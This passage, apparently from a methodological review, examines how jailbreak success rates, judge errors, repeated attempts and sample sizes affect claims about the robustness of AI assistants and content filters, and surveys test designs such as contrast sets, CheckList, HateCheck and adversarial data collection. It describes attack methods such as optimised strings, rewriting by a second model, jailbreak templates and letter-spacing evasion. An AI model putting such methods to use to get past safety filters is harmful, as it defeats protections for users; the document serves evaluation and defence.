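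AI providers have the best evidence of what attackers write, since their logs contain real attacks, and some publish reports about accounts they have banned for misuse. These reports can confirm that attackers make a certain kind of request, but not how common it is, because providers choose which cases to describe and know only about the misuse they detected.

### What agreement between benchmarks shows

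Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, found that HarmBench and JailbreakBench rank models almost identically, even though differences in the wording of requests might be expected to change the ranking. They tested ten models on 200 HarmBench behaviours and the 100 from JailbreakBench, allowing up to ten attempts per behaviour. One attack added an optimised string of characters to the request, another had a second model rewrite the request after each failure, and a third put it into ready-made templates. The rank correlation between success rates on the two benchmarks was between 0.96 and 0.99, depending on the attack.

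Shared prompts explain some of this close agreement, as Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge. Chao and colleagues took 27% of JailbreakBench's behaviours from HarmBench and the competition dataset behind it. But more than half of the behaviours are original, so shared prompts are unlikely to explain all of the agreement.

Shared methods probably explain more of the agreement between the two benchmarks' rankings. Both benchmarks used the same models, attacks, judge and number of attempts. The models also differed widely (the template attack's success rate on HarmBench ranged from 50% to 100%), so small differences between the benchmarks would rarely change the models' ranking. When Desai and colleagues compared refusal tests that did not all share a scoring method, the rankings often disagreed. A stricter check would rank the models on only JailbreakBench's 55 original behaviours and use a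 different judge.

The table shows some of the attack success rates. "Safety-trained" refers to a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training.

| Model | Attack | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Optimised string | 36% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B, safety-trained | Optimised string | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3-4B | Rewriting by a second model | 98% | 96% |
| Qwen3-4B, safety-trained | Rewriting by a second model | 75% | 74% |
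| Qwen3-8B | String optimised on another model | 15% | 6% |

The two benchmarks also give fairly similar levels of risk in most rows. The exception is the last row, where the success rate on HarmBench is 2.5 times as high. The attack in that row most resembles an outsider's situation, since the attacker prepares the string without access to the target model.

Even if two benchmarks ranked filters identically, the rates they report could be wrong for real attacks. Suppose one filter lets through 2% of the requests in a benchmark and another lets through 4%. If careful attackers get 30% of their messages past the first and 50% past the second, the benchmark ranks the filters correctly but makes both look far safer than they are. A second benchmark with similarly blunt requests would probably agree with the first.

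The judge can also count failed attacks as successes. If this happens equally often on both benchmarks, it raises both success rates without reducing the agreement between them. In one of Ehghaghi and colleagues' examples, the original request was for a way to download files from The Pirate Bay without getting caught. By the tenth attempt, the second model had turned it into a request for a guide to sharing open-source software. The target model gave a harmless answer, and the judge counted the attack as a success.

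The choice of attack, by contrast, can reverse a ranking. On both benchmarks, the extra safety training made Qwen3-4B easier to attack with an optimised string but harder to attack by rewriting. For a given attack, a buyer would therefore choose the same model with either benchmark, but would still have to find out which attack users are likely to try.

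## How much do the judge, the number of attempts and the number of prompts affect the result?

Two teams can test the same assistant with the same attack and requests and still report very different success rates, because they may use different judges or allow different numbers of attempts. Each team may also send too few requests to tell a good system from a bad one.

The company can test its filter without a judge if every test message is clearly harmful, because the filter either blocks a message or lets it through. But the company also has to know what its assistant does with the messages that get through, so a judge has to read the replies.

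### How judge errors change the success rate

Let $a$ be the true success rate, the share of attacks that really produce a harmful reply. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that it recognises as harmful. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly calls harmful. A share $a$ of all replies is harmful, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of those. It also flags a fraction FPR of the remaining $1-a$. The expected attack success rate is therefore, as Chouldechova and colleagues show,

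$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot a + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

Suppose that 2% of attacks succeed, and that the judge flags 90% of harmful replies (its TPR) and 5% of harmless ones (its FPR). Among 1,000 replies, it flags 18 of the 20 harmful ones and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The tester reports 67 successes, or 6.7%, which is more than three times the true rate. Nearly three-quarters of those successes are false alarms. With this judge, an assistant that never gave a harmful reply would still have a reported attack success rate of 5%.

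The same judge underestimates high success rates. If 80% of attacks succeed, it counts 73% as successful. Its false positives and false negatives cancel out when the true rate is one third.

A judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal these distortions. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that attackers defeat half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured attack success rate can still be 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge's true and false positive rates are 76% and 16% on the first system but 90% and 30% on the second.

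In one published case, the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models. With a judge that applied fixed rules, a jailbreak's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

### How accurate are real judges?

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 replies from HarmBench's validation set. HarmBench's own classifier recognised 97.4% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of the replies it flagged were harmless. These figures and the classifier's accuracy imply a false positive rate of about 16%. The other three judges, small chat models that Gao prompted for the task, rarely flagged harmless replies but recognised only 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful ones. If half of all replies were harmful, the weakest of these three would report an attack success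 rate of about 3%.

Gao did not tune the chat models' instructions, so better wording might have helped. The 16% also depends on the harmless replies in this dataset, because a judge will raise fewer false alarms when most replies are plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

A larger comparison shows how much the choice of judge can affect the result. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) used eight models to label the same 900 replies from Qwen2.5-7B as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish, with the same instructions for each model. The table gives the results for five of the models.

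| Judge | Complied | Did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 58.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 61.2% |

The judges roughly agree on how often the model refused, but the compliance rates they report differ by a factor of 25. The smallest judges mostly labelled harmful answers as evasions, apparently because many of the attacks asked for the answer as fiction or history, and the judges' instructions listed fiction as a sign of evasion. On 900 replies from another model, Llama-3.1-8B found no compliance at all, yet it agreed with Gemini on 78% of the labels. Gemini labelled 71.6% of those replies as refusals, so a judge that always answered "refusal" would have agreed with Gemini nearly as often. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often a judge used each label, which would have exposed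 this problem.

Even without the three smallest judges, the highest compliance rate was about twice the lowest. No judge in the study is a reliable standard for the others. On a sample of 99 replies, the weighted compliance rate was about 27% according to human annotators and 17% according to Gemini.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and collected 6,642 human labels of the replies. The attack, the model and the category of harm varied between settings, and each can change what the replies look like. For example, an attack may produce garbled text, and propaganda is harder to recognise than explicit violence.

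On average, four published judges did only slightly better than chance on a subset of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful. On replies to undisguised requests, HarmBench's classifier was 45% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% accurate for the larger Gemma model. Another judge's AUC (0.5 is chance) on Llama's replies ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because they often gave the same wrong answer.

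Gao found the same HarmBench classifier to be 90% accurate. Much of the gap between this and the coin-flip result probably comes from how Schwinn and colleagues chose their replies. People labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded nearly all the plain refusals. If 90% of the replies in a run are refusals, and a judge labels those correctly but guesses on the rest, its overall accuracy is 95%. The coin-flip result therefore measures how accurate judges are on difficult replies, not how often they miss harm in a whole run.

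But the success rate depends on the difficult replies. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 replies that the first judge flagged to be harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, apparently by mistake.) An ASR based on those flags alone would have been far too high.

### Can testers correct for the judge?

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for $a$:

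$$a = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

In the first example, this gives (6.7 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 2%, which is the true rate. In practice, testers estimate the error rates from replies that people have labelled, and those estimates are uncertain too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty.

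The interval can be wide when successes are rare. Suppose people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies, and the judge classifies 90 of the harmful ones and 95 of the harmless ones correctly. If the measured ASR is 6.7%, the interval for the true rate runs from 0% to about 6%, even with an unlimited number of test replies. With 2,000 labelled harmless replies and the same error rates, it narrows to between 0.8% and 3.1%. Labelling more harmful replies would hardly help, because almost all the uncertainty at low success rates comes from the FPR.

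Gao and Schwinn's team use a simpler correction, which multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful replies the judge missed, and it works only if the precision was measured on the same kind of test. HarmBench's classifier had a precision of 83.5% in Gao's data, where about 45% of the replies were harmful. If only 2% were harmful and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, the measured ASR would be nearly 18% and the precision about 11%. Multiplying that ASR by 83.5% would still give almost 15%. Gao therefore advises testers to measure precision on labelled replies from the test itself.

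Reusing one set of human labels for several models is also risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), a judge marked two models' answers to biology exam questions. The gap between its TPR and FPR was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Correcting both scores with the same error rates can put the worse model ahead, and one such comparison in Fiedler's study did so with high apparent confidence. The study used exam answers rather than harmful replies, but Schwinn's results suggest that judges of harm also err differently from model to model. A company comparing two assistants should therefore have people label some replies from each.

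### From one attempt to hundreds

A chat model's replies are partly random, so an attacker who fails once can simply ask again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$ = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 20 attempts, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392. A small classifier usually gives the same answer to the same message, so someone trying to get past the company's filter would have to change the message between attempts.

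The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. A research team reported that its new attack succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an established one. For the new attack, the team generated 392 replies to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one and counted a success if the judge accepted it. The established attack got only one reply per request, and a fairer test would have given it 392 as well.

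Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone. They sent Chu and colleagues' 160 questions unaltered to Llama 2 7B and generated 50 replies to each at a high randomness setting. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the questions. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88% on this model, also with about 50 attempts, and many had stayed below 60%. A jailbreak that succeeds on 60% of the questions after 50 attempts may therefore be worse than no jailbreak at all. The 83% is not a measure of how unsafe the model is, because the two studies' judges were not identical and some of the questions are harmless.

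False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts too. The table compares a perfect judge with one that has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. It shows the expected success rates if each attempt has a 0.5% chance of producing a harmful reply and the judge's errors are independent.

| | One attempt | At least one success in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 0.5% | 22% |
| Imperfect judge | 1.4% | 52% |

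This probably explains a reversal that Schwinn and colleagues report. One of their attacks makes random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after they corrected for precision.

### Why a one-attempt rate can't predict the rest

The formula for $N$ attempts assumes that every request has the same chance of success. If instead one request in a hundred always works and the others never do, the one-attempt success rate is again 1%, but it stays at 1% after 392 attempts. The success rate over many attempts therefore depends on how the chances vary between requests, which can't be worked out from the average.

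Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness of Llama 2's replies. At most settings, about 20% of requests succeeded on the first attempt. The share that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with the randomness, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into a method of prediction in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have resisted all $N$ attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-k}$, where testers estimate $k$ from a smaller number of attempts. For instance, if 40% of requests have survived 100 attempts and $k$ is 0.3, about 20% should survive 1,000.

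The method used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts, with an average error below 2 percentage points. Simpler extrapolation was off by 12 points. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

These predictions hold for one combination of attack, model and judge. They also treat attempts as independent, so they don't cover an attacker who adapts after each failure.

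### Measuring the attacker's effort

Attacks that make the same number of attempts can still require very different amounts of computation. Inserting a request into a ready-made template takes almost no computation, whereas an attack that optimises a string of characters may run the model over a hundred times before each attempt. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore propose compute-aware evaluation. They add up the arithmetic operations that an attack needs, including those of the target and the judge, and plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded so far against this total. The curve shows how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on a given share of requests.

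The table gives their HarmBench results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. One TFLOP is a trillion operations.

| Attack | Success rate after ten attempts | Average computation to break half the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 94% | 23 TFLOPs |
| Rewriting by a second model | 97% | 39 TFLOPs |
| Optimised string | 73% | 400 TFLOPs |

The optimised-string attack used the most computation and succeeded least often, so an attacker would have little reason to use it. Testing with this attack alone also makes larger models look much safer. Succeeding on half the requests with an optimised string took 20 times as much computation on this model as on the half-billion-parameter version, but less than three times as much with templates.

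Computation is a rough measure of effort, however, because it leaves out skill, the time spent inventing an attack and the risk of losing an account. The amounts are also small at this scale. The runs with optimised strings took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics card for 200 requests, or at most about three minutes per request. A tenfold difference in computation would hardly matter to someone who wants one answer, though it would matter to someone sending millions of messages.

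The success rates also depend on the judge. Ehghaghi's team used Llama-3.1-8B, which missed almost all cases of compliance in Bin Safi's study. There, however, the model had to choose among four labels, while Ehghaghi's team asked it for a yes or a no. A judge's error rates depend on both the model and its instructions, so testers can't take them from someone else's study.

### When a weak attack makes a system look robust

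A low success rate may mean that the system is strong or that the attack is weak. For example, a team that attacked Qwen3-4B only with an optimised string would have thought it fairly robust, although rewriting the requests worked for almost all of them. Ehghaghi and colleagues also point to a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attack to each of 12 recent defences. Their success rates were above 90%, whereas the original tests of those defences had reported rates near zero.

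Text classifiers can appear robust to attacks even when they aren't. Many attack programs change a word, check whether the classifier's confidence has dropped, and keep the changes that lower it. If the classifier reports almost 100% confidence in every prediction, the program can't detect which changes help, and its search fails.

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) produced this effect deliberately. They rescaled a film-review classifier's confidence scores to almost 100%, which changed none of its decisions but raised its accuracy under TextFooler, one of the synonym attacks, from 18% to 54%. An attack that uses only the final label would have fooled both versions equally often. They also found that some training methods meant to improve robustness cause the same overconfidence by accident, and that most of the apparent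 gain vanished once they rescaled the scores to normal levels. The vendor's 85% could be inflated in the same way, so the company should ask whether the attack relied on confidence scores and what those scores were.

As a more general check, Kaur suggests running the same attack on a system known to be unsafe. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely against a safe system, so it is good evidence of safety. If the campaign succeeds against only 10% of unsafe systems and 5% of safe ones, failure is almost equally likely either way and is almost no evidence of safety. The same is true of a campaign that succeeds against nearly every system. Without this kind of comparison, a buyer can't judge from the success rate how strongly a failed attack suggests that a system is safe.

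### What zero failures can show

Vendors like to report that a system passed every test, and the number of prompts determines what this can show. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent prompts produce no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

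The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

For 520 prompts, this gives the upper bound of 0.57% mentioned earlier, which still allows about 5,700 failures in a million attempts. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a test of 520 prompts will find no failures 95% of the time, even though a million attempts would produce about a hundred. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, a tester needs almost 30,000 independent prompts without a failure.

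The bound also assumes a perfect judge. If the judge detects only 6% of harmful replies, as the weakest judge in Gao's test did, zero reported successes in 520 prompts are compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%. Even with a perfect judge, the bound covers only prompts like those tested, each sent once.

### What benchmarks of the present size can show

Kaur, who works at the research arm of the security company APIsec, argues that critics often overstate their case and that existing benchmarks are large enough to support some useful claims. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic behind this argument, and the figures below are correct.

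At a failure rate of 1%, 299 independent prompts are enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. AdvBench and HarmBench both exceed this number. A test of 138 prompts without a failure is twice as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, and one of 458 is ten times as likely. A tester who initially thought the two rates equally likely could therefore become fairly confident of the lower one. If the rates were instead 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 prompts without a failure would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

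Kaur adds that, when the failure rate is near 1%, a test with no failures is stronger evidence of safety than a test with one. At a rate of 1%, a tester should expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so finding just one also suggests that the true rate is lower. That one failure is still a flaw that the vendor should fix.

Comparing two systems takes many more prompts than ruling out a high failure rate. Suppose a vendor halves its assistant's failure rate from 1% to 0.5% and tests both versions on 520 prompts. It should expect about five failures before the change and two or three after it, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. Kaur puts the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference, at 22.6%. For a power of 80%, the vendor would need nearly 3,700 prompts for each version.

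### Similar prompts count for less

All these calculations treat the prompts as independent, but a model that refuses one request for a phishing email will probably refuse the next one as well. Survey statisticians adjust for such clusters with the design effect:

$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1+(m-1)\rho \qquad n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{\mathrm{DEFF}}$$

Here $m$ is the average number of prompts in a cluster, and $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The effective sample size $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the number of prompts divided by the design effect.

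AdvBench has about nine prompts for each of its 58 distinct behaviours. The table shows how this could affect the upper bound after a test without failures.

| $\rho$ | Effective number of prompts | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 289 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 104 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 58 | 5.0% |

Even a $\rho$ of 0.1 reduces AdvBench's effective sample size to just below the 299 prompts needed to rule out a failure rate of 1%. Kaur's more optimistic conclusions therefore apply to a benchmark with 520 varied prompts, and may not apply to AdvBench.

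These bounds are rough, because the design effect describes how clustering widens the uncertainty of an average, and the bounds come from putting the effective sample size into the rule of three. Kaur recommends a model that represents the clusters directly. With either method, a test without failures gives no information about $\rho$, since every result is the same. Testers have to estimate $\rho$ from a system that sometimes fails, or assume a cautious value.

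Generating several replies to each prompt also creates clusters. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic. The company sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in all, and reported harmful responses to four of the prompts, which gives a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But users receive individual replies, and the rate per reply can't be calculated from these figures because the card counts prompts with at least one harmful reply, not the harmful replies themselves. Similarly, an expert who sends a hundred messages in one campaign, each based on the last answer, has run only one trial.

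### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Testers can learn more from a small set of prompts by measuring how likely each one is to cause a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a given prompt would lead the model to produce harmful output, even when it normally refused. The highest of these probabilities is likely to be higher in a larger set of prompts, and the researchers found that it grows predictably. They fitted a line to the ten highest values in the test, on a transformed scale, and extended it to predict the highest value in larger sets.

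Jones and colleagues forecast the risk for 90,000 queries from only 900, and came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. That is a wide margin, but an ordinary test of 900 queries without a failure would have given only an upper bound of 0.33% on the failure rate. The main obstacle for the company is access, because most of the experiments used the probabilities that the model assigns to specific words, which a vendor can see but a customer often cannot. Jones and colleagues also assume that the later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt, so a forecast would hold for next month's traffic only if nobody found a better attack in the meantime.

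## Can better-built test sets support stronger claims?

More prompts and a more accurate judge can't fix a test whose items give away the answer, leave out the company's users or appear in the vendor's training data. Researchers have designed test sets to address these faults. The company can borrow from several of them, but none fixes all the faults.

### Small edits that change the correct label

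For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts made small edits to items from existing test sets. These edits usually changed the correct label, whereas an adversarial attack changes a text's wording but not its correct label. In one negative film review, the experts changed a director's effort that adds up to "so very little" into one that comes "to fruition" and made a few matching edits, which turned the review positive. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set.

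Small edits mostly preserve any annotation artifacts in the original. A model that relies on an artifact therefore tends to give the original and the edited version the same label and get one of them wrong. Gardner's team built contrast sets for ten datasets and measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right. The table shows three results (F1 scores for DROP, accuracy for the others).

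| Dataset | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |
| DROP (questions that often need arithmetic) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |

People scored 94.3% on original IMDB reviews and 93.9% on edited ones, so the edits had not made the reviews confusing. BERT got at least one version wrong in 22% of the IMDB pairs. That is almost exactly the sum of its error rates on the two versions, so it seems to have hardly ever got both wrong. Because there were two possible labels and each edit reversed the correct one, getting exactly one version right meant giving both the same label, so BERT's typical failure was to miss the reversal.

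For the company's filter, an expert could change "Tell me how to steal her password" to "Tell me how to stop him stealing her password". A filter that blocks every message containing "steal" and "password" would do well on a test made only of harmful messages, but it would wrongly block the second message. Contrast sets can expose a filter that looks robust because it blocks too much. They don't show what happens when an evader keeps the goal and changes the words, so they can supplement attacks but not replace them.

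Gardner and colleagues had experts edit test items without watching a model's answers, so that the resulting contrast sets would not reflect one model's quirks. Most edits took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 edited items. The researchers also warn that passing a contrast set can't confirm that a model has the ability being tested.

### Tests of named abilities

An overall score doesn't show what went wrong. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, addressed this with CheckList, a method borrowed from software testing. Testers fill in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation or misspellings, and whose columns are three types of test:

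- **Minimum functionality:** simple labelled examples of one ability, often generated from a template. "The food is not poor" should not count as negative.
- **Invariance:** changes that should not affect the answer, such as adding a random web address to a tweet.
- **Directional expectation:** changes that should move the answer one way if at all. Adding "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive.

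Sentiment classifiers sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed at least 90% of the time on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Adding random web addresses and usernames changed up to a quarter of one product's answers. Microsoft's own team, which already tested its classifier extensively, spent about five hours using CheckList, which provides a list of abilities to test and templates for writing the tests, and found many bugs it hadn't known about. In a separate study, 18 practitioners each tested a model for two hours. Those given the list and the templates found 6.2 serious bugs on average, compared with 2.2 for those given neither.

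Invariance tests need no labels, so the company could run them on its own messages immediately. It could misspell one word in each of 1,000 logged messages and count how often the filter's decision changes. But Ribeiro and colleagues say that CheckList can't be used directly for worst-case security problems. An evader looks for the most damaging misspelling, and random misspellings give only a rough idea of what that search would find.

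In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied the approach to hate speech. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 29 tests with 3,728 cases. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hateful statement, and eleven cover harmless statements that resemble them. Five annotators checked each case. The table gives the accuracy of two commercial products, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, on some of the tests.

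| Test | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hatred ("I hate immigrants") | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Hate with spaces inside words ("k i l l") | 74.0% | 22.5% |
| Hate with numbers for letters | 68.2% | 16.2% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| All hateful cases | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All harmless cases | 48.2% | 86.6% |

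A test made only of hateful messages would have missed Perspective's main weakness, and one made only of harmless messages would have made SiftNinja look good, mainly because it flagged almost nothing. These results are from 2020 and 2021, and the products may have changed since. They also are not error rates for ordinary traffic, because the harmless cases were designed to be difficult.

HateCheck's test cases average nine words. They leave out humour because each case needed a clear label, and people disagree about when a joke is hateful. Röttger and colleagues say a good result shows only the absence of a particular weakness, and would regard broader claims as misuse.

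### Testing the neighbourhood of each item

A model can resist attacks on the items in a test set and still be fragile on sentences that differ from them by a word. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested for this in two steps in *Double Perturbation*. They first replaced up to six words of a film-review sentence with plausible substitutes from a language model. The new sentence had to sound natural but could mean something else. They then swapped one word for a synonym and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed.

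For example, one review compares a film to "a bad high school production of grease". Swapping "bad" for "unhealthy" did not change the answer of a classifier trained to resist synonym attacks. When "grease" was first replaced with "musicals", the same swap changed the answer from negative to positive.

Against another specially trained classifier, GeneticAttack (one of the synonym attacks discussed earlier) succeeded on 23% of items. The two-step search found a nearby fragile sentence for 96% of them, usually by changing only one or two words in the first step. The search could choose among a great many sentences and needed only one fragile sentence per item, so the 96% is not the classifier's error rate.

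Some of the failures may also be spurious. When people judged 100 of the constructed sentences, the synonym swap left the sentiment unchanged in only 71%, compared with 85% for the original reviews. The experiments used only SST-2, so the 96% may not hold for other text. Still, the method is useful for testing a filter that a vendor has tuned to a known test set. The company could change the subject of each test message before attacking it, for instance from a password to a bank card.

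### Asking people to fool a model

Experts and programs tend to test for weaknesses somebody has already thought of. Adversarial data collection instead pays people to find new ones in a working model. The best-known example is ANLI, a natural language inference dataset that Nie, Williams and colleagues collected in three rounds (*Adversarial NLI*, 2019).

In each round, a crowdworker saw a passage and a target label and wrote a hypothesis that fitted the label. If the model predicted the label correctly, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model was wrong, at least two other people checked the label. The test sets contain only examples that the model got wrong and that passed this check. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and gave it to the workers to attack.

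| Round | Model under attack | Hypotheses that were confirmed model errors | Average time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 199 seconds |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | 8.1% | 355 seconds |
| 3 | Stronger RoBERTa models, more varied passages | 8.6% | 284 seconds |

The last two columns also measure robustness, since they show how hard people had to work to fool each model. The finished test sets were hard too. A RoBERTa model trained on all three ANLI rounds and several older datasets scored 92.6% on SNLI but 44.4% on ANLI's third round.

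Nie and colleagues also kept some writers' work out of the training data. Before training on ANLI, BERT scored about 20% both on those writers' items and on the whole test set, so the items were not harder than the rest. After training on all three rounds, it scored 46.3% on those items and 50.5% overall. BERT had apparently learned some of the other writers' habits. Geva and colleagues found the same effect with older datasets.

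*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public web platform with four tasks. For hate speech, trained analysts wrote 41,255 entries over four rounds, and 43.9% of the entries were confirmed model errors. The model trained on the resulting data scored 94% on HateCheck.

Test items written to fool a model become a static test once researchers publish them. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for instance, evaluates language models on the development set from ANLI's third round, which people wrote to fool RoBERTa about five years earlier.

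### Does a hard test measure the right thing?

Bowman and Dahl object that collecting a model's failures guarantees a difficult test but not a relevant one. The selection removes examples that the attacked model already handles, including those that test skills the task needs. It can also reward a model for making different mistakes rather than fewer. Suppose filters A and B each miss 10 of the same 100 harmful messages, with no overlap between their misses. On a test built from A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores 100%, although each catches 90 of the original 100 messages.

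They propose four criteria for a benchmark, which would apply to the company's filter roughly as follows.

| Criterion | For the filter |
|---|---|
| Good performance should imply robust performance on the task in that domain | The messages cover the ways the company's users write and the ways evaders disguise requests |
| Labels should be accurate and unambiguous | Reviewers agree on whether each message breaks the company's rules |
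| The test should have enough statistical power | It has enough messages to detect a difference that would change the decision |
| The test should reveal harmful social biases and not reward them | It reports wrongful blocking and missed attacks for each group |

The third criterion gets harder to meet as systems improve. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.

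Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested part of the objection. They used each of 18 models to filter easy items out of four datasets. Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for almost every model. On MNLI, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But the models' ranking depended on which model was used for filtering, and all but the weakest fell several places on tests filtered using them. Annotators had also disagreed about a disproportionate share of the remaining items.

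The evidence is more limited for items that people write. On ANLI's second and third rounds, most of the models Phang and colleagues tested scored near chance, while RoBERTa, the model the items were written to fool, scored well below chance.

Repeating the process doesn't necessarily help. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, assume that developers can always train a model with an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ on the current data, and that annotators find all its mistakes. Combining the models from three rounds by majority vote then reduces the error to the order of $\epsilon^2$, for example from 10% to about 1%. Further rounds aren't guaranteed to reduce it more, because later models can get wrong what earlier ones got right. If some labels are wrong, mislabelled items also make up a growing share of the data.

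That result describes the worst case, and results in practice can be better. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of adversarial data collection on ten passages. For the first four rounds, ordinary data produced better models. By the end, models trained on the adversarial data made 26% fewer errors than those trained on ordinary data, on a test that experts had written without a model. This supports using adversarial data to train models, but not necessarily to score other systems.

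Kiela and colleagues accept several of the criticisms. They suggest attacking several models at once, keeping the items from every round, and also testing on naturally collected text. They admit that nobody can account for the weaknesses of future models. An ANLI item cost about $1, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for a validated item in SNLI or MNLI. They think the extra cost is worthwhile if the tests stay useful for longer.

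Much of the objection doesn't apply to a company looking for faults in its own filter, because evaders also look for whatever that filter gets wrong. But the objection is strong against using messages that fooled one filter to compare it with another. For a fairer comparison, Bowman and Dahl themselves suggest measuring how hard it is to find valid failures in each system.

### Sampling from real use

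The company needs a sample of its own messages to measure how often a filter fails in practice, because none of these designs measures that. A simple random sample is inefficient because harmful messages are rare. If 1% of messages are harmful, reviewers have to read 10,000 to find about 100.

The company can instead sample suspicious messages more heavily and correct for it afterwards. If message $i$ had a chance $\pi_i$ of selection, and $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful message that the filter missed and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of missed messages is

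$$\hat{T} = \sum_i \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

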